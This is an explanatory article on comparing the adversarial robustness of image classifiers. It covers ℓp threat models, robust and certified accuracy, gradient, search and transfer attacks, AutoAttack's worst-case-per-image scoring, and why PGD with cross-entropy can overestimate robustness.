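# Why comparing robust vision models takes several kinds of adversarial attack

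## Robust accuracy, threat models and the three kinds of attack

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the function from labelled examples. According to the American standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way in 2013 to compute small changes to a picture, often unnoticeable to a person, that make such a network return the wrong label. The search for such a change is an adversarial attack, the altered picture is an adversarial image, and a model that keeps its correct answers under attack is robust. Researchers compare robust models by attacking them and counting the images on which the attacks fail. That count depends on the attack as well as the model, which complicates the comparison.

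A computer stores a picture x as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network turns these into one score per class, and the label f(x) is the class with the highest score. An adversarial image for x is a picture x′ that is close to x but whose label f(x′) differs from the correct label y.

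### Measuring the size of a change

"Close" needs a ruler, and the usual rulers are the ℓp norms. The ℓ0 norm of a change counts the values that moved at all. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the moves, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary straight-line distance), and the ℓ∞ norm is the single largest move. A change can be small in one norm and large in another, as two changes to a CIFAR-10 picture show, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1:

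| Norm | Every value moves by 8/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

ε is the most an attacker may change an image, measured in the chosen norm. For CIFAR-10 the most common setting is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value in the image rise or fall by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0 because the result must still be a valid image. Some papers write the same limit as ε = 8. Others round it to 0.031, which is slightly smaller, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists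 models tested at that limit separately.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Comparisons of classifiers depend mostly on the capabilities, and the term often refers to them alone. Croce and Hein define the threat model as the set of valid pictures within distance ε of the original picture x, written here as S(x).

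The definition assumes that changes this small don't alter the true class, so if x shows a frog, every image in S(x) does too. It is also crude, because it excludes other changes that preserve the class. A slight rotation, for example, changes many colour values by a large amount, so it falls outside any of the usual allowances. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp threat models match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are exact enough to test. They add that a model that fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. This judgement is plausible, but they offer no proof.

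With a threat model in place, robust accuracy on n test images is an average of worst cases:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the model labels x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the minimum over S(x), a single misclassified x′ makes the whole image count as 0. S(x) includes the unchanged picture, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. A larger ε enlarges S(x), which can lower the score but not raise it.

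*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses the same idea using a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. It takes the largest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause, then averages this over all images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this average the adversarial risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, robust accuracy is 1 minus the adversarial risk.

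As defined, robust accuracy depends on the model, the images and the set of allowed changes, not on the attacker's knowledge or computing time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that increasing the time needed to find adversarial images from one second to ten does not make a model more robust.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Unlike the average, the minimum in the formula is hard to compute. If colour values stay whole numbers, an allowance of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or up to about 10^3780 pictures around one CIFAR-10 image. Nobody can try them all, and random sampling is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Attacks therefore use a directed search.

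If an attack returns an image, anyone can check whether it lies within ε of the original and whether the model mislabels it. If both hold, the minimum for the original image is 0. If the attack returns nothing, either S(x) contains no adversarial image or the attack missed one, and its output is the same in both cases. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a "negative goal", because it is the claim that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks cannot establish.

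The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it can be far too high. Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that puts a denoising network in front of a classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. With ε = 2/255, the defended model classified 75% of images correctly when the attack was built against the classifier alone. An attack through both networks reduced accuracy to 0%. The model was equally fragile in the first test, which therefore overestimated its robust accuracy by 75 percentage points.

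### Proofs, and the word "certified"

A lower bound requires a proof, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form. The margin for each wrong class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. If every margin stays above zero across all of S(x), no allowed change can alter the predicted label.

Finding the exact smallest margin is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), and exact methods can take exponential time. Many verifiers, the programs that look for such proofs, therefore use a larger, simpler set guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. The final ranges are wider than the true ones but always contain them. If the margins are positive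 throughout these ranges, the image is certified. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which such a proof succeeds.

Like a failed attack, a failed proof is inconclusive, because the verifier's ranges may have been too wide. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) report an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which one computationally intensive verifier certified 22% of the images. Also running a looser verifier that needs less computation raised the share to 36% for the same model.

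For one set of images and one threat model, then:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

On one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are close, at 93.32% and 93.96%, but for many networks the gap is much larger. It is easy to overlook that the two figures bound the same robust accuracy only if they use the same threat model. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm beside accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, and although each number is meaningful by itself, they do not form a lower and upper bound on one quantity. Some certificates also hold only with a stated probability, as *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) explains, because the method averages the network's answers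 over many noisy copies of a picture and has to estimate that average from a sample.

Passing a set of attacks does not certify a model, however large the set. If 60% of images survive AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, then robust accuracy is at most 60%, and certified accuracy could be anything from 0 to 60%. "Empirical robust accuracy" usually means a figure that comes from attacks, but Maleki and Adibi use the term for the share of images that verifiers prove robust, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It therefore helps to check whether a number in an unfamiliar paper counts failed attacks or completed proofs.

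### What information each kind of attack uses

Gradient-based attacks use the target model's weights to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every colour value, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard tool, takes many smaller steps and after each one moves the picture back into S(x) if it has left. One backward pass through the network gives a direction for all 3,072 values at once, so these attacks need little computation for what they achieve. They fail under gradient masking, where the gradients are zero, noisy or misleading although adversarial images exist.

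Search-based attacks use only the target's outputs, so they don't depend on its gradients. They try a change to the image, run the network on the result, and keep the change if the output has moved towards an error. Each run of the network is a query. The output may be the full list of scores or just the winning label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) separates label-only attacks from score-based ones, and *BlackboxBench* (2023) keeps the division. Square Attack, the search-based member of AutoAttack, uses scores. Croce and Hein allow it 5,000 queries per image, compared with 100 iterations for each run of their gradient-based attacks.

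In a transfer-based attack, the attacker builds an adversarial image on a surrogate model, usually by following its gradients, and then tries the image on the target. This can work because different networks often make mistakes on the same altered images. How well it works depends on how similar the two models are, and the ImageNet denoiser looked strong because the surrogate in that test lacked the denoiser. Mądry and colleagues report a milder case, a CIFAR-10 model with 64% accuracy under transfer and 46% under their strongest gradient-based attack. Both figures are upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, so the 64% adds no information once the 46% is known.

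NIST also sorts attacks into white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box, where the attacker can do little more than send queries. Someone comparing published models normally has the weights and can use every method. Search and transfer attacks are still worth including because they can expose errors that gradient-based attacks miss.

### Adversarial training

Most of the models in these comparisons are adversarially trained. Each training step attacks the current batch of images, typically with PGD against the network's current weights, and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem of finding the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss. Melis and colleagues point out that because PGD can miss the worst case, adversarial training minimises a lower bound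 on that loss, whereas certified training typically uses an upper bound. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Testing such a model with the attack it trained on may overstate its robustness. Uesato and colleagues checked this with SPSA, an attack that estimates a direction from the network's outputs alone. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model scored 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and PGD failed but SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images. This is a good sign for PGD training, though they describe it as far from conclusive. Training against a single-step attack is riskier, and they cite earlier work in which it led to gradient masking.

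### More attacks or more threat models

A paper that reports tests against "many attacks" may have done one of two different things. The first is to run several attacks within one threat model. Each attack then gives an upper bound on the same robust accuracy, and combining them image by image gives a bound at least as tight as the best of them. Croce and Hein count an image as broken if any of their four attacks succeeds on it, which lowered the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a large pool of attacks and calls the best result per image the attack frontier.

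Or the paper may have changed the norm or the ε from one test to the next. Each change defines a different robust accuracy, so a score for one is not a more precise estimate of another. For example, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10, lets an attack change a single colour value by 127 steps out of 255, while an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows only 8. But the ℓ2 limit rules out changing every value by 8 steps, which the ℓ∞ limit allows, because that change has an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Carlini and colleagues accordingly hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model does not break the defence, though the finding may still be useful.

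Changing the threat model can change how defences rank. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked published defences by their AutoAttack scores while varying ε. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. A reader who needs a model that withstands both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes can define the threat model as the union of the two sets and take the worst case over both kinds of attack. An evaluation that runs only one attack per norm isn't thorough, even though it covers several threat models. Each of its figures comes from a single attack and may be a large overestimate.

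## Why the worst case over several attacks is the score to compare

Comparing models takes several attacks because overestimates of robust accuracy differ between models. If every model's score were too high by the same amount, even a large overestimate would not affect the comparison. Two models with robust accuracies of 40% and 30% might score 60% and 50%, for example, and the ranking and the gap would still be right.

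### How overestimates distort a comparison

Write R(M) for the true robust accuracy of a model M, and oₐ(M) for the overestimate that attack a produces on it. M's score under the attack is then R(M) + oₐ(M). Subtracting the score of a second model N gives

$$\text{measured gap} = \underbrace{R(M) - R(N)}_{\text{true gap}} + \underbrace{o_a(M) - o_a(N)}_{\text{difference of overestimates}}$$

The formula matters because of two premises. The first is that an overestimate is never below zero, because an attack can miss a failure but can't produce a false one. Uesato and colleagues, who call the corresponding shortfall in adversarial risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack, contrast this with ordinary testing, where the measured error may be too high or too low by chance and a larger sample of images reduces the discrepancy. Testing a weak attack on more images makes the estimate more precise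 but doesn't remove the overestimate.

The other premise is that the overestimate depends on the model. Uesato and colleagues attacked published defences again and calculated a minimum for each original overestimate. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it was more than 65 percentage points for PixelDefend, which cleans up a picture with a generative model before classifying it. For an adversarially trained model, they could show only that it was above zero. The original tests had used different attacks, which might explain some of this difference, but the overestimates still varied when Croce and Hein ran the same attacks on every model. One of these attacks, a version of PGD that uses the standard training loss (cross-entropy), overestimated the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group by at least 0.7 points. On a 2020 model by Pang and colleagues, it left 89.48% accuracy where other attacks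 left none, an overestimate of 89.48 points. Using that attack alone would have put a broken model far ahead.

If model N is truly more robust than model M, M will still score higher when testing overestimates M's robustness more than N's, by a margin larger than N's true lead. Small true differences are therefore the easiest to reverse, and most papers that propose a new defence claim an improvement of a few points.

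### Taking the best attack for each image

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give a rule for combining attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: take the best attack for each image, then average over the images. If A is the portfolio and a(x) is the picture that attack a returns for x, the score is

$$\text{worst case over attacks} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

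This is the formula for robust accuracy, except that the minimum is taken over the few images the attacks returned instead of all of S(x). No other way of combining the same results gives a tighter upper bound. AutoAttack scores models this way, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers.

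Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the rule "attack bundling" and compares it with two common ways of reporting results. One, used in many papers, is to compute the accuracy under each attack and report the lowest. This picks the best single attack for the whole test set, so it gives the right answer only if one attack is the best on every image. Goodfellow gives an example with 100 images and 100 attacks, where each attack fools the model on a different image. The lowest accuracy under any single attack is 99%, but the worst-case accuracy is 0% because the model fails on each image under one of the attacks.

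Other papers report results for many attacks in a long table, which encourages readers to judge a model by its overall performance. In Goodfellow's made-up example, a model has a 1% error rate on unaltered images and 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. Its average accuracy under attack is 62%, but an attacker would use the third attack, which reduces accuracy to 1%. Adding a fourth attack that never works would raise the average to about 72% without any change to the model, whereas no added attack can raise the worst-case accuracy. Goodfellow considers the separate scores useful only for diagnosing gradient masking.

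The per-image rule usually makes little difference, as Carlini and colleagues observe. In Croce and Hein's results for 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, the worst case over four attacks was at most 0.3 points below the best single attack for 19 of the models, and the largest difference was 2.17 points. Most of the benefit of using several attacks comes from having at least one that works on each model. The per-image rule can lower the score by up to about two more points, which can still decide a close ranking.

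Carlini and colleagues give another reason for the rule: comparisons made without it end in statements such as "A is more robust against attack X, and B against attack Y". These don't establish whether A or B is more robust overall, particularly if X is strong and Y is weak.

The rule assumes that an attacker can try every attack and keep what works. Anyone who has the model's weights can do this on a private copy. Goodfellow mentions exceptions, such as an attacker who sees the image only at the last moment and has no time for many attempts. If a model randomises its answers, an image that fooled it once may not do so again, so he suggests keeping the image that does best on average over repeated runs.

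### A ten-image example

The following numbers are invented. Two models, M and N, both label ten unaltered images correctly, and three attacks then try to fool them:

- Attack A fools M on images 1 to 4, B fools it on images 3 to 6, and C fools it on image 7.
- All three attacks fool N on images 1 to 5 and on no others.

| Score | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 60% | 50% |
| Attack B alone | 60% | 50% |
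| Attack C alone | 90% | 50% |
| Average over the attacks | 70% | 50% |
| Best single attack | 60% | 50% |
| Worst case over attacks | 30% | 50% |

M ranks ahead of N under each attack alone, on the average over the attacks, and under the best single attack. N ranks ahead only in the worst case over all the attacks, because the attacks fool M on different images. Together they fool M on images 1 to 7, so M withstands every attack only on images 8, 9 and 10. The attacks all fool N on the same five images, so N withstands every attack on the other five.

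Agreement among several attacks therefore doesn't establish which model is more robust. Someone who saw only the first three rows might well take the agreement as confirmation. The separate percentages can't correct this mistake because they don't show which images each attack succeeded on. For the same reason, the per-image rule can't be used to combine results from two papers that each publish only a table of accuracies.

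### Would one stronger attack do?

One attack would be enough if it found an adversarial image whenever one existed, because it would never overestimate a model's robustness. Running a single attack would also save computing time. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a single gradient-based attack, the Probability Margin Attack, and uses it to test adversarially trained ImageNet models on a million images. At that scale, AutoAttack's search-based component alone could need up to five billion queries. The larger test gave markedly different results from the standard ImageNet test set, so there is a trade-off between running more attacks and testing more images.

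No known attack is that reliable, however. Carlini and colleagues write that "there is no universally strongest attack", because each one makes assumptions about the model and can do badly where they fail. Croce and Hein measured how badly. For each of AutoAttack's four members, they found the model on which it fell furthest behind the best of the four:

| Attack | Largest shortfall, in percentage points |
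|---|---|
| PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss | 89 |
| Square Attack, which is search-based | 70 |
| FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that works | 59 |
| PGD variant with a loss of their own design | under 12 |

If only one of the four attacks can be used, the strongest overall is the best choice, and it would be good enough for many comparisons. On a model by Carmon and colleagues, its score was only 0.01 points above the worst case over all four. But on a model by Xiao and colleagues, its score was nearly 14 points above the worst case, because Square Attack was much more effective there. Comparing the two models by the strongest single attack would therefore overstate the second model's robustness relative to the first by about 14 points, and you couldn't detect this error from that attack's results alone.

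Using one strong attack is a reasonable shortcut when the models are similar, for example networks that differ only in size and share a training method. It's a poor choice when one of them contains a new component, because the evidence that the attack is strong comes from models without that component. Even a single attack often applies the per-image rule without people noticing. Many attacks start several times from random points and keep whichever run succeeds, which Goodfellow notes already amounts to bundling.

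How much a second attack adds depends on how different it is from the first. For instance, the basic iterative method is PGD without the random starting point, and Carlini and colleagues see little use in running both. Croce and Hein chose dissimilar attacks for AutoAttack, hoping that at least one would work on any given model and that the others would succeed on different images. Greedy selection applies the same idea by repeatedly adding the attack that succeeds on the most images that the attacks already chosen failed on.

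### When an extra attack makes a comparison worse

Adding an attack never raises a model's worst-case score, so it can't increase the overestimate of that model's robustness. But a comparison of two models depends on the difference between their overestimates, which can grow.

In the invented example, suppose that M's true robust accuracy is 30%, but that N also has adversarial images near images 6, 7 and 8, which none of the three attacks found. N's true robust accuracy is then 20%, so M is better by 10 points. Attack A alone gives 60% for M and 50% for N. Both scores are 30 points too high, but the gap between them is correct. Adding B and C lowers M's score to its true value of 30% and leaves N's at 50%, which reverses the correct ranking and makes N seem better by 20 points.

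Models on a public leaderboard may not all be attacked equally hard. According to *RobustBench* (2020), its maintainers welcome adaptive attacks from outside researchers, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. This is sensible, but a model that attracts such an attack ends up with a score closer to its true robustness than a model nobody has studied. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard therefore lists both each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. The AutoAttack figures come from the same test for every model. The best known figures are more accurate, but they also depend on how much effort people have put into attacking each model. Carlini and colleagues advise authors to quote an earlier defence's accuracy under the later attacks that reduced it, which stops a refuted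 claim from circulating but doesn't even out the effort. For a fair comparison of two models, any new attack should be run on both. If it exploits a peculiarity of one, somebody should also have looked for peculiarities in the other.

The worst case is still the better score to compare, because nobody can know whether two large overestimates cancel. The distortion is the difference between two non-negative overestimates, so it can't exceed the larger one. It must therefore be small if both overestimates are small, but it can be large if either is large.

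Adding attacks also narrows the range of possible true gaps between two models, even when it moves the measured gap further from the true one. M's true lead over N is at most M's worst-case score minus N's certified accuracy, and a new attack can lower that limit but never raise it. A ranking becomes certain once one model's certified accuracy exceeds the other's worst-case score. For example, one of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested has a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and none of the other eight scored above 92.83% under AutoAttack. No future attack within that threat model can move it from first place, though the order of the other eight could still change.

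### Are attacks at ε = 8/255 unrealistically strong?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the setting that RobustBench reports most often, changes images so much that even a simple detector can identify them. They attacked a convolutional network that had no adversarial training, then ran the altered images through a detector that combines a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, with a standard classifier trained to tell altered images from unaltered ones. They measured the share of images that fooled the network and also went undetected.

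On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the better of two detectors that used only the pictures caught every altered image. Two older attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, look for the smallest change that works. They also fooled the network every time, but 53% of DeepFool's images and 43% of Carlini–Wagner's escaped the detector. Higher resolution made AutoAttack easier to detect. On ImageNet, the share of its images that escaped the same kind of detector fell from 11% at 32 pixels wide to 4% at 64 and under 1% at 128. The 2024 revision of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* adds that human observers can spot the changes too. Lorenz and colleagues worry that such a severe benchmark discourages methods that would help in practice.

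This objection is mostly about the threat model, and the per-image rule works at any ε. The experiment's own results at smaller limits also weaken the objection. On the 128-pixel ImageNet pictures, AutoAttack at 0.5/255 still fooled the network every time, and about half of its images escaped the detectors that used only the picture. Detectors that also used the network's internal values still caught most of them, and on CIFAR-10 the attack's success rate at that limit fell to 23%, so the objection still has some merit. The experiment also provides little evidence about combining attacks. AutoAttack runs each later attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and PGD alone fooled this unprotected network on 99% of the CIFAR-10 images, so AutoAttack's first attack probably produced almost all the altered images that the detector caught.

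More seriously for the objection, catching one altered picture doesn't show that S(x) contains no others. If a system includes a detector, a proper test needs attacks that fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Lorenz and colleagues used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and colleagues regard surviving such attacks as a bare minimum.

A mathematical proof also gives reason to doubt that detecting adversarial examples is much easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a detector robust up to distance ε could build a classifier equally robust up to ε/2. Suppose this classifier receives an altered picture within ε/2 of an original x. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier uses the label the detector gives. If the detector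 rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds lies within ε of x, where by assumption the detector never accepts a picture with a wrong label. The search is far too slow to use, but the proof helps check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A claim of 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 with a detector implies 90% at 4/255 without one, when the best classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79%. For 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, the claimed robustness implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

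Some researchers use weaker attacks because AutoAttack is so severe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), citing Lorenz and colleagues, uses the fast gradient sign method and PGD instead, partly because AutoAttack left nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. This is a mistake for ranking robustness. If two models both have a robust accuracy below 10%, the true gap between them is under 10 points, and any larger gap under a weaker attack at the same ε comes from overestimating their robust accuracy. In two of the set-ups in *Beyond Accuracy*, the score under the weaker attacks rose while the score under AutoAttack stayed the same, although the differences weren't statistically significant. Reducing ε while keeping the strong attacks is a better way to distinguish between fragile models.

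The objection is partly right, because 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 pictures show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a model that reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, then showed people the altered images that fooled it. From this small study they estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer fit their original labels. A model that changes its answer on such an image is arguably correct, but its answer counts as an error. This most affects comparisons between the highest-scoring models, where a few points may come from invalid images. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε, from zero up to the point where every attack succeeds. Plotting the worst case over attacks at each ε shows whether a model's lead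 depends on the largest changes.

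## Gradient-based attacks and how they fail

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks, two versions of PGD and FAB, use gradients. Each addresses a weakness of the original PGD attack, and those weaknesses affect some models far more than others. One of these weaknesses largely explains why PGD with its usual loss missed almost every error on the model by Pang and colleagues.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

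PGD changes a picture to raise the loss L without leaving S(x), the set of allowed pictures. Under an ℓ∞ limit each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\ \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π stands for projection, which returns the nearest picture in S(x). A run goes as follows:

1. Start from x itself or, more often, from a random picture in S(x).
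2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get its derivative with respect to every colour value.
3. Raise each value by α if its derivative is positive, and lower it by α if the derivative is negative.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the valid range, back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check the label.

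With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value of 100 can reach its ceiling of 108 in four steps, and a fifth step upwards has no effect. Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, because when every value may move by up to α, a small step raises the loss most if every value moves by the full α. Under an ℓ2 limit, PGD follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

The loss has many separate peaks within S(x), so a run might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different pictures, but for each image the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only the gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks.

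The conjecture has held up well on their own CIFAR-10 model. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD on it. The strongest left the model with 44.81% accuracy, and their improved version with the same loss left it with 44.56%. But the conjecture is about how high the loss can go, so it doesn't cover cases where the loss has zero gradient or can be high while the predicted label is still correct.

### Fixed steps, early plateaus and Auto-PGD

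The best step size for PGD varies from model to model. When Croce and Hein increased it from ε/10 to 2ε, accuracy under attack fell from 17% to 4% on a CIFAR-10 model by Mustafa and colleagues, but rose from 2% to 10% on one by Chan and colleagues. Using either step size on both models would therefore make one of them look more robust than it is.

Running the attack for longer doesn't solve this. In runs of 1,000 iterations, the loss stopped rising after the first few unless the steps were extremely small, and the runs with extremely small steps ended no better. A reported evaluation with 1,000 iterations may therefore be little harder on the model than one with 50. Standard PGD also doesn't check whether the loss is still rising, so it can't respond when progress stops.

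Auto-PGD, their replacement, requires the user to choose only the number of iterations. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to carry a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and halves it when progress is poor. Each update also includes momentum, a share of the previous move:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k} - x^{k-1})\right)$$

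Here z is the image that an ordinary PGD step would produce. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work that found momentum can steady the direction of successive steps and make an attack more effective.

Auto-PGD considers halving the step size only at set checkpoints. With 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and adjusts more often towards the end. It halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

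- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. If the loss rises slightly on four steps and falls back on the fifth, 80% of the steps count as successful even though the attack makes no overall progress. Shorter steps search a smaller area, so after each halving of the step size, Auto-PGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

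With the standard loss, Auto-PGD left accuracy about one point lower than the best fixed setting did, averaged over 43 models. It did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on models where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that the gradients of these models are so unhelpful that PGD works better with huge steps, which make it a kind of informed random search.

### Why a very confident model has no gradient

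A good schedule can't help if the gradient is zero. PGD's usual loss is the cross-entropy, which uses probabilities calculated from the network's class scores, or logits. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

and the cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Written out, it is −z_y + log Σ e^{z_j}. The derivative of the second part is the sum of the logits' gradients, each weighted by its class's probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the whole gradient can be rearranged as

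$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each bracket is a direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, and its weight is the wrong class's probability. When the model gives the correct class almost all the probability, every weight is close to zero, so the gradient is too, even if the directions in the brackets are useful to an attacker.

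Very small gradients wouldn't matter to PGD in exact arithmetic, because it uses only their signs. But networks usually run in single precision, which can't represent numbers much smaller than 2⁻¹²⁷. Smaller gradients are rounded to zero, which has no sign, so PGD doesn't change the image.

In a two-class model whose correct class leads by 2 in logits, the wrong class's weight is 0.12. Multiplying both logits by 10 raises the lead to 20 and cuts the weight to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying them by 100 raises the lead to 200 and cuts the weight to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer stores as zero. PGD still works on the first model but is useless on the third, even though all three agree on the label of every picture and so have the same adversarial images and robust accuracy.

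Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations of PGD on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, using 1,000 test images and ε = 0.031, after dividing the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

In a full-size test of the unscaled model, six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) all left accuracy at 78.94%, compared with 81.30% on unaltered images. This agreement doesn't show that the test was thorough, because it is also what you would expect if none of the attacks could move from its starting point. With a loss that doesn't depend on probabilities, accuracy fell to about 40%, so the PGD results had made the model look much more robust than it was.

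Croce and Hein (2019, final version 2020) report a similar experiment on the model by Pang and colleagues in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. The model kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD with a step size of either ε/10 or ε/2. After they divided the logits by a million, which gave PGD a gradient to follow, accuracy fell to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one.

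Gradient-based attacks can fail even when nobody has deliberately hidden the gradient. Pang and colleagues trained a model with a new loss and warned that PGD on the cross-entropy performed much worse against it, so they attacked the new loss instead. They reported 31.4% robust accuracy, which was still far too high.

### A high loss without an error

Cross-entropy has another defect, which has nothing to do with rounding. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the label depends on whether some other class has overtaken it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, illustrate this with two altered versions of one picture in a ten-class problem:

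| | Correct class | Leading wrong class | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30% | 20% | 1.196 | Correct |
| Second version | 35% | 57% | 1.057 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy would prefer the first version, which fails. They call such pictures "high-loss non-adversarial examples".

An attack can raise the cross-entropy loss without causing an error, but only up to a limit set by the number of classes, K. The model can misclassify an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, which means a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69. If the loss exceeds log K, the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so another class must have a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction may be right or wrong. The upper limit is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand, so this failure can occur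 over a wider range of losses when there are more classes.

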